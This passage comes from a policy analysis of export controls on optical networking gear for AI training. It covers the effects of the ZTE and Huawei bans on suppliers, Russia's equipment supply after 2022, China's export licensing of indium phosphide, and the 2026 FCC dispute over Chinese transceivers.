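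### Huawei's market position since 2018

Research firms sell their full rankings to subscribers, so public data on Huawei's position are incomplete. Adams put its share of the world optical market at a record 36 percent in the second quarter of 2018, but this is an unusually high baseline because ZTE was not operating for most of that quarter.

Huawei's share of all telecom carrier spending on network equipment was a little over 20 percent in 2019 and 2020 and fell to 18.9 percent in 2021, according to IEEE ComSoc's *MTN Consulting on Telco Network Infrastructure* (2022). The restrictions hurt most in late 2020 and 2021, as Huawei's stockpiles began to run down. By the first half of 2025, Huawei's share of the telecom equipment market was about three percentage points higher than when the restrictions began, according to Dell'Oro data in RCR Wireless' *Telecom equipment market rebounds*.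 Huawei also had the largest share of the optical systems market in 2025.

The two firms define the market differently, so subtracting one firm's share figure from the other's doesn't measure the recovery. Both figures are consistent with Huawei losing some market share around 2021 and later regaining it. Sales to Chinese carriers helped Huawei recover, but they also make market share an imperfect measure of technology, because a vendor whose largest customers have few other choices can lead in revenue with equipment a generation behind.

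It is less clear how Huawei replaced what it lost. Fairman and colleagues found that 87 percent of Huawei's outside investment after the first restrictions went to microelectronics companies, mostly established private firms in China. They found no increase in Huawei's own microelectronics patents, and concluded that it was funding suppliers rather than bringing the work in-house. But Huawei had set up its investment arm only a month before the Entity List decision, so there are almost no earlier investments to compare. Patents are also a poor guide to manufacturing know-how, which companies often keep secret.

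### What American suppliers lost

The bans also hurt several American component makers. Acacia Communications' *Form 8-K* (2018) covers the first full quarter of the ZTE ban. Semiconductor Today's *Oclaro's quarterly revenue falls 5%, but 100G CFP2-ACO sales again breaks record* (2018) does the same for Oclaro, a maker of coherent modules and lasers that Lumentum later bought.

| Supplier | Customer lost | Customer's share of revenue beforehand | First effect |
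|---|---|---|---|
| Acacia | ZTE | 30% in 2017 | Revenue of $65.0 million, 18% lower than a year earlier |
| Oclaro | ZTE | 18% in fiscal 2017 | Revenue of $120.9 million, 5% lower than the previous quarter |
| Lumentum | Huawei | 18% in the latest quarter | Revenue forecast about 8% lower |
| NeoPhotonics | Huawei | 44% in the latest quarter | Revenue of $68.2 million, a third lower than the previous quarter |

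Acacia's shares lost more than a third of their value in a day, but the businesses recovered fairly quickly. Oclaro's revenue rose 9 percent the next quarter, helped by new shipments to ZTE (Semiconductor Today, *Oclaro quarterly revenue rebounds by 9% to $131.7m*, 2018). Acacia forecast $90 million in revenue for its next quarter, only $14 million of it from ZTE. Even without ZTE, it expected to sell 17 percent more than it had during the ban.

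Other customers were buying more at the time. Worldwide transceiver sales rose during the quarter of the ZTE ban, according to IEEE ComSoc's *LightCounting* (2018), and cloud companies spent 80 percent more on optical infrastructure in the first half of 2018 than a year before. NeoPhotonics' sales to companies other than Huawei grew by 18 percent in the quarter when Huawei's orders stopped. Fairman and colleagues found that the Huawei sanctions had hurt the profits of only one American supplier, NeoPhotonics.

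Vendors now have more than a year of orders waiting, so they could absorb the loss of a customer even more easily and would have less reason to lobby against a long embargo. But weaker lobbying would not have saved the ZTE ban, which ended because the US and Chinese presidents made a deal. An AI control aimed at China would be at least as tempting to trade away.

### Russia after 2022

Wilde writes in *Can Russia's SORM Weather the Sanctions Storm?* that Russia's communications networks relied heavily on Western technology before the invasion. Nokia and Ericsson announced in 2022 that they would leave Russia. DFRLab's *Russia's digital tech isolationism* (2024) attributes the wider departure of technology companies to sanctions, Russian restrictions, concern for staff and support for Ukraine. It adds that around 100,000 Russian technologists had left the country by December 2022, so operators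 lost engineers as well as equipment.

Russian telecom operators responded in three ways, according to the German foreign-policy institute DGAP. They imported leading brands without the manufacturers' approval, bought from lesser-known makers in Asia and Israel, and turned to domestic products. None of these fully met their needs.

The amount of optical transport equipment that entered Russia is unknown. Russia stopped publishing detailed customs data in 2022. The international customs code for this equipment also covers ordinary routers and switches, so even complete records would not show how many coherent transceivers arrived. The evidence supports the claim that supply got worse, but is not enough to estimate by how much.

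The largest Russian maker appears to be T8, which says it ranked first by volume in the country's market for multi-wavelength systems in 2023–24. In its product brochure, T8 claims 30 percent of that market and about 10,000 units of equipment installed each year. It also says it has put more than 135,000 km of networks into service, including over 37,000 km at 100 to 600 Gb/s per wavelength.

Those are a vendor's marketing figures, and the distances are totals for more than two decades of work, much of it done before the war. Russian foundries are many generations behind TSMC and can't make a modern coherent DSP, so T8's faster systems almost certainly contain imported chips. T8 is good evidence that Russia can design and install complete systems, but there is little reason to think it can do so without imports.

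Still, even T8's slower equipment would be enough for some training, since eleven wavelengths at 100 Gb/s could keep up with training the 671-billion-parameter model. A shortage of AI chips limits Russian developers far more than a shortage of optics does.

Russia later lost its domestic supply of the fiber itself. Ukrainian strikes in April and May 2025 damaged its only optical fiber plant, in Saransk, and the plant had not reopened by February 2026, The Moscow Times (2026) reports. Russia now depends entirely on China for fiber, but it avoided an absolute shortage because China, a large producer, was still willing to sell. If China joined an agreement that restricted coherent equipment, Russia would lose China as a fallback supplier of that equipment, and its domestic makers would have to find chips elsewhere.

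### From one company to a whole industry

An embargo on all of China's optical makers would differ from the ZTE ban in ways that favor each side. In 2018, Huawei could fill ZTE's orders because it still had access to American parts and a foundry in Taiwan. If every Chinese vendor lost its imported DSPs and lasers at once, none could use foreign parts to fill the others' orders. The market was also shrinking in 2018, so vendors had room for new customers. If a buyer outside China lost a Western supplier today, the other suppliers would quote delivery dates into 2028.

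China's industry is, however, less exposed now than ZTE was. Huawei has since described its own wavelength switch, and ZTE its own tunable laser. In 2018, Cignal AI saw no source for either kind of part outside the United States. Neither company has shown that it can make these parts in quantity without foreign materials, but Chinese vendors would no longer start from nothing under an embargo. They have also known for eight years that they can lose a supplier suddenly, so they have probably not let their stocks run low again.

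The evidence is mixed on skeptics' frequent claim that bans lead countries to replace foreign parts with domestic ones. Cignal AI argued in 2018 that the ZTE ban would not speed up China's efforts to make its own components, because Huawei and others were already heavily engaged in that work. If so, Western suppliers would lose their place in Chinese equipment before long even without an embargo. But ZTE kept using foreign-made chips once it was allowed to, which suggests that Chinese companies will put off replacing a better part for as long as they can buy it. Both can be true, since a government can pay for domestic alternatives that companies don't use until they need them.

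Supporters of denial can fairly conclude that a sudden, complete cut-off stops a dependent company within weeks, that suppliers in allied countries may join in before their governments require it, and that a company can remain dependent on foreign chips for years after a scare. They can also conclude that partial controls waste this advantage. Huawei kept buying coherent parts for more than a year after it was put on the Entity List, so a new control on DSPs would need to cover foreign foundries from the first day, with no grace period for chips in production.

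Skeptics can fairly conclude that damaging a vendor does not necessarily damage its customers' networks. There is no good evidence in any of the three cases that a determined operator went without a long-distance link for long, and Huawei kept its lead in optical systems after losing its foundry. An AI developer would need a few hundred transceivers, while these bans tried to stop the supply of tens of thousands. Based on these cases, a surprise embargo might delay new Chinese links by months, and perhaps by a year or two for vendors without their own DSPs. Such an embargo would be hard to repeat, and the cases provide no evidence that a limit could last a decade.

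## China's hold on optical materials and modules

If the United States cut Chinese companies off from coherent equipment, Beijing could respond by restricting exports of indium phosphide, the semiconductor used in nearly all lasers for high-speed optical modules. China has required licenses for those exports since February 2025, and slow approvals have contributed to shortages and higher prices for American laser makers. Chinese companies also make most of the world's direct-detect modules, including many in American datacenters. In the second half of 2026, the US government considered banning imports of new models of Chinese modules, and the largest American cloud companies objected.

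The proposed ban is a restriction on imports rather than on AI training, and its supporters justify it by the risk of spying and sabotage. It would hardly affect coherent modules, but it is the best recent evidence of the consequences a government faces when it interferes with the optics that AI companies buy.

### From indium to module

Indium is a soft metal that refiners recover mostly as a by-product of zinc. Mining Weekly's *China's control over indium phosphide exports threatens AI data centre rollout*, a Reuters report from June 2026, puts China's share of world indium output at 70 percent in 2024. Wafer makers combine purified indium with phosphorus, grow the compound into a single large crystal and slice it into wafers, also called substrates. The laser maker or a specialist then deposits thin light-emitting layers on the wafer. The laser maker cuts the wafer into chips, and a module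 maker packages them with the other parts.

| Step | Main companies | China's position |
|---|---|---|
| Indium | Zinc refiners in several countries | 70 percent of world output |
| Wafers | Sumitomo Electric and JX Advanced Metals (Japan), AXT (United States), Yunnan Germanium and Guangdong Xiandao (China) | AXT makes most of its wafers in China |
| Light-emitting layers | VPEC and LandMark (Taiwan), and some laser makers | Delays to AXT's permits disrupted both Taiwanese companies |
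| Lasers | Coherent Corp. and Lumentum (United States), Mitsubishi Electric and Sumitomo Electric (Japan) | Growing, but behind in the most advanced lasers |
| Direct-detect modules | Innolight and Eoptolink (China), Coherent Corp. | About 60 percent of world revenue |
| Coherent modules | Cisco's Acacia, Marvell and Ciena (United States), Nokia (Finland) | Small outside China |

China's hold is strongest at the wafer step, largely because AXT, a California company, makes indium phosphide wafers in China and needs Beijing's permission to ship them to American customers. AXT is the world's second-largest maker of these wafers and the main supplier to Coherent Corp. It and Sumitomo, the largest maker, together produce almost 80 percent of the world's supply, so AXT's share is below 40 percent. JX makes about 10 percent. Even if Chinese-owned companies make all the rest, factories in China probably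 produce no more than half of the world's supply.

China's 70 percent share of indium production overstates its leverage, because optics need little of the metal. World output is roughly 1,000 tonnes a year, and most of it goes into coatings for display screens. Guangdong Xiandao plans to make 40 tonnes of indium phosphide crystals a year, which would contain about 31 tonnes of indium. Refiners outside China produce about 300 tonnes of indium a year, enough for nine or ten projects of that size. Other countries could therefore get enough indium, but analysts told Reuters that a new wafer plant usually takes two to three years to start production.

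### What a coherent module needs

Every coherent module needs indium phosphide or a similar compound for its laser. Lithium niobate can replace that compound only in the modulator, while silicon photonics can replace it in both the modulator and the detectors.

Switching to silicon would therefore reduce the indium phosphide in each module but not eliminate it. AXT's finance chief, Gary Fischer, lists silicon-photonics transceivers among the causes of rising demand for his company's wafers, according to Semiconductor Today's *AXT’s revenue grows 162% year-on-year to record $73.4m in Q3*.

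A coherent link needs very little indium phosphide. Suppose each transceiver uses 50 square millimeters, which is probably a high estimate, and half the chips are defective. A 6-inch wafer would then supply about 150 transceivers, slightly more than the 144 on Internet2's 57.6 Tb/s link. Cignal AI forecast 200,000 modules of the 800 Gb/s ZR family for 2026, which would take about 1,300 wafers. Yunnan Germanium alone is expanding its capacity to 450,000 wafers a year, though many of those are probably smaller than 6 inches.

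A 6-inch indium phosphide wafer now costs about $5,000, up from roughly $1,400 before the controls, according to The Next Web's *China tightens indium phosphide checks as AI demand climbs*. Under the same assumptions, the increase adds about $24 to the cost of a coherent transceiver that sells for thousands of dollars. Module makers could easily pay that, so the danger to them is that wafers or lasers might not arrive at all.

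A severe shortage would hurt makers of direct-detect modules most, because datacenters buy those modules by the million. Laser makers could prioritize coherent modules, or the US government could order them to. China could therefore slow the growth of the American optics industry, but it would have trouble stopping a particular coherent link. Western governments would face the same problem if they tried to cut off China's DSPs.

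China could withhold other materials too. Cignal AI warns that China's rare-earth controls could cut off supplies of optical isolators, small parts that prevent reflected light from disturbing a laser. The amplifiers in line systems also need erbium, a rare earth, though only in tiny amounts.

### Export permits since February 2025

Beijing has relied on slow licensing instead of an outright ban. As The Next Web points out, a permit that never arrives has the same effect as a ban and is harder to challenge. AXT's Chinese subsidiary received its first permits in late June 2025, more than four months after the controls began.

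The permits remained unpredictable after that. AXT forecast revenue of $27 million to $30 million for the last quarter of 2025 but took in $23 million. Semiconductor Today's *AXT’s Q4/2025 revenue constrained by delay in China export permits* (2026) attributes the shortfall mainly to China's Ministry of Commerce issuing fewer permits than expected. In May 2026, AXT called export permits "the most significant challenge we currently face", Mining Weekly reports.

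Coherent Corp., an American laser maker, warned of a shortage that same month. About a week later, its chief executive, Jim Anderson, joined the business delegation that accompanied President Trump to China, partly to raise the delays. American and Chinese trade negotiators also discussed the permits in Seoul before Trump met Xi Jinping on May 14 and 15. In June, Reuters reported Anderson's appeal.

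Buyers have looked for other suppliers. LandMark signed a long-term contract with Sumitomo in April 2026. Sumitomo told Reuters that the controls had not affected its production, but a person familiar with the Chinese industry said that Sumitomo uses much of its wafer output itself. Coherent Corp. is doubling its indium phosphide wafer capacity in Texas this year and plans to more than double it again by the end of 2027.

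AXT's sales have grown quickly. The figures below come from its quarterly results, including those reported in Semiconductor Today's *AXT returns to profit, driven by record quarterly revenue from InP*.

| Quarter | Total revenue | Indium phosphide revenue |
|---|---|---|
| April–June 2025 | $18.0 million | $3.6 million |
| July–September 2025 | $28.0 million | $13.1 million |
| January–March 2026 | $26.9 million | $13.6 million |
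| April–June 2026 | $47.6 million | $30.7 million |
| July–September 2026 | $73.4 million | $54.3 million |

This growth is weak evidence that China has relaxed its controls. Prices have more than tripled, and AXT doesn't need an export license to sell wafers to laser makers inside China. Customers in China provided over half of AXT's revenue in the second quarter of 2026, so it exported less than $24 million of indium phosphide that quarter.

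Permits seem to have become less of an obstacle in recent months. According to research cited in CFi.CN's *AXT磷化铟爆发式增长 光互连核心供应商地位夯实* (2026), a brief item on a Chinese financial site, AXT has largely secured permission for its shipments in the last quarter of 2026. AXT expects record revenue of about $90 million for that quarter. Its order backlog has passed $500 million, and it is rationing wafers among all its customers because it can't make enough. Factory capacity may now limit supply more than permits do. But the licensing system remains in place, and officials could slow approvals again without announcing a policy change.

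Some American companies are becoming more exposed to China's hold on optical materials. In July 2026, Lumentum agreed to buy wafers from AXT until the end of 2031 and paid $43.5 million in advance to reserve capacity. Lumentum had mainly bought from Sumitomo and JX, whose exports don't depend on Beijing.

### The dispute over Chinese modules

American officials also worried about finished modules from China. In October 2025, Deputy Secretary of War Stephen Feinberg recommended adding eight Chinese companies, including Innolight and Eoptolink, to the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies. The Foundation for American Innovation's *China's Hidden Point of Leverage* (2026) argues that Innolight and Eoptolink supply most of the high-speed transceivers in American datacenters. The Pentagon later added Innolight to the list.

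The FCC's Covered List is a stronger tool. Most electronic devices need FCC authorization before anyone can import or sell them in the United States, and equipment on the list can't get it. The list traditionally named companies, but in December 2025 the FCC began adding categories of foreign-made products, starting with drones. It added consumer routers in March 2026 and power inverters and advanced robots in July. Morrison Foerster's *Foreign-Produced Technology in the Crosshairs* explains that models the FCC has already authorized can stay on sale, but new versions need an exemption.

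Reuters reported in early August that the FCC was drafting a similar measure for new models of Chinese transceivers. According to Reuters, officials hoped to publish it before the end of the year, but the FCC could still change or shelve it. Shares in Lumentum, Coherent Corp. and Applied Optoelectronics, another American module maker, rose 7, 11 and 18 percent.

Cignal AI doubts that Chinese transceivers are a genuine security risk. It notes that they have no management connection to the outside world and cannot store or analyze the data passing through them, which cloud companies often encrypt. This is a good argument against fears of large-scale data theft, but a weaker one against fears of sabotage, because firmware could disable a module at a set time without an outside connection.

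In September, the FCC completed new equipment authorization rules that did not cover transceivers. Kwon (2026), in *중국산 광트랜시버, 美 규제서 제외…AI 데이터센터 업계 '안도'*, cited the South China Morning Post's report of the omission and described relief among datacenter companies. The FCC could still add transceivers to the Covered List separately. Also in September, members of Congress from both parties introduced a bill to keep Chinese-made transceivers out of sensitive federal systems.

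American companies tried to stop the FCC's plan. *Microsoft presses Trump to scuttle ban on Chinese data centre tech* (2026), AsiaOne's copy of a November 11 Reuters report, says Microsoft and a few other companies met White House officials within weeks of the August news. The Information Technology Industry Council, a trade group, had written to the FCC on August 13 asking it not to list transceivers.

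The same report describes a possible compromise that would ban only modules capable of 3.2 Tb/s. Makers don't expect to produce those in volume until 2028, so American companies would have time to expand. The ban would not cover the 800 Gb/s and 1.6 Tb/s modules that datacenters are installing now, or current ZR modules.

A week later, Reuters reported the plan was moving forward anyway. Amazon, Google, Meta, CoreWeave and Cisco had also attended the White House meeting, according to AsiaOne's *Trump's China data centre curb advances despite Amazon, Google, Meta lobbying* (2026). Reuters' sources said the administration could still shelve the plan, and the FCC had not commented publicly.

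### What a ban would cost

Chinese companies sell about two-thirds of the world's datacenter transceivers and earn about 60 percent of the revenue, according to Counterpoint Research's *Innolight, Coherent, Lumentum* (2026). Counterpoint expects that Western makers could not replace Innolight's and Eoptolink's output within 12 to 24 months. *Banning New Chinese-made Optical Transceivers Is a Blunder* (2026), published in the Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, uses the same estimate to argue against the ban.

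The companies at the White House meeting said they might need up to a decade to comply. They had an incentive to give a high figure, and neither research firm gives an estimate that long. But Cignal AI expects that the contract manufacturer Fabrinet would need years to replace the Chinese makers. It sees the main shortage in assembly and testing, since most advanced lasers already come from outside China.

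A delay in getting modules could idle the far more expensive chips they connect. The Foundation for American Innovation reports that one cluster of Nvidia's GB200 chips needs nearly 18,500 transceivers. John Miller of the Information Technology Industry Council warned that chips cloud companies had already bought "literally could just sit there" until transceivers arrived.

A control on coherent equipment would affect far fewer modules. If it were an export control aimed at China, American cloud companies would lose no supplies directly and might object only to the risk of retaliation. If it required a license for every large link in the United States, it would burden Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft, which quickly got a meeting at the White House in 2026. But the draft ban survived their lobbying for at least three months, so their opposition would not necessarily stop a license requirement.

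Equipment makers might not reliably support a control either. Cisco owns Acacia, a leading maker of coherent modules, yet it joined the companies objecting to the ban on Chinese ones. This may be partly because equipment brands can resell modules that Chinese companies build. Cignal AI asks whether a ban would cover an Innolight module with a Cisco label.

The FCC has tried to close such gaps for companies on the Covered List. According to the FCC's *Protecting Against National Security Threats to the Communications Supply Chain* (2026), the agency clarified in 2025 who counts as a product's maker, to prevent evasion through rebranding. In July 2026, it also barred new devices that contain a listed company's "logic-bearing" hardware if it would have barred the same devices had they come from that company. If the FCC listed Innolight by name, these rules could affect many other brands.

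Objections to the FCC's approach go beyond transceivers. CCIA (2026), a trade group for computer and communications companies, told the FCC in September that the agency's wider use of the Covered List could disrupt trusted suppliers without a matching gain in security. The FCC has already had to revise some listings, exempting certain drones within two weeks of listing them and later narrowing its definition of power inverters.

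Such reversals could make companies less willing to build replacement factories. Cignal AI says that contract manufacturers need confidence that the rules won't change again in six months. The Trump administration had already excluded optical modules from its 2025 tariffs, and the Commerce Department shelved restrictions on Chinese datacenter equipment after a trade truce that October. A control on AI links would also need to stay in place through changes in trade policy if governments wanted companies to spend years adapting to it.

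### Retaliation and mutual dependence

At the White House meeting, the American companies warned that China might respond to a ban by stopping exports of indium phosphide. Beijing has not publicly threatened to do this, but Cignal AI notes that the Chinese embassy promised "all necessary measures" against any action that materially harmed China's interests. China's Commerce Ministry had already punished an American testing company over its work with the FCC.

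Stopping AXT's exports would cost China little in lost sales. AXT earned $54.3 million from indium phosphide in the third quarter of 2026, partly from customers inside China. Innolight alone earned $2.6 billion from datacenter optics in the first quarter, nearly 50 times as much. An export ban could still hurt Innolight, which buys lasers from American and Japanese companies that need indium phosphide.

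Counterpoint Research therefore describes the two industries as interdependent. Innolight and Eoptolink rely on foreign lasers and DSPs, and foreign buyers, mainly American cloud companies, provide more than 90 percent of their revenue from the most valuable modules, 800 Gb/s and 1.6 Tb/s. If China cut off the wafers or the United States cut off the DSPs, companies in both countries would suffer.

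Cignal AI calls the situation "mutually assured destruction" but also says that the United States has limited leverage and could not respond if China withheld key parts. That probably understates American leverage. The United States could cut off the supply of Broadcom's and Marvell's DSPs, which Chinese module makers would struggle to replace quickly. But this would also stop production of modules that American datacenters are waiting for, so the threat might not be credible.

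China may be better placed than the United States to endure a break in trade. Counterpoint says Chinese cloud companies mostly use slower modules because US export controls have limited their access to advanced AI chips. AXT's sales to laser makers in China more than doubled in each of the first two quarters of 2026, which suggests that local laser production is growing fast. The United States could reduce its exposure by expanding wafer production in Texas and buying more from Japan, but new plants would take years and Lumentum has just committed to AXT.

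A US export control on coherent equipment seems to risk more than it would gain. China can probably supply its own AI links at 400 Gb/s per wavelength, while Chinese retaliation could slow construction of American datacenters for a year or more. Even a small chance of that could outweigh the benefit of delaying some Chinese links by months. The risk would be lower if the United States waited until new wafer plants opened, but Chinese companies would have those same years to develop better DSPs and lasers.

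Under an agreement that included China, mutual dependence could help deter violations. Innolight earned 87 percent of its 2024 revenue outside China and Eoptolink 78 percent, so losing foreign customers would hurt both badly. China could withhold export permits for indium phosphide if the United States broke the limit. Both penalties would take time to work and would hurt the country imposing them, so neither government could be sure that the other would use them over a single undeclared link.
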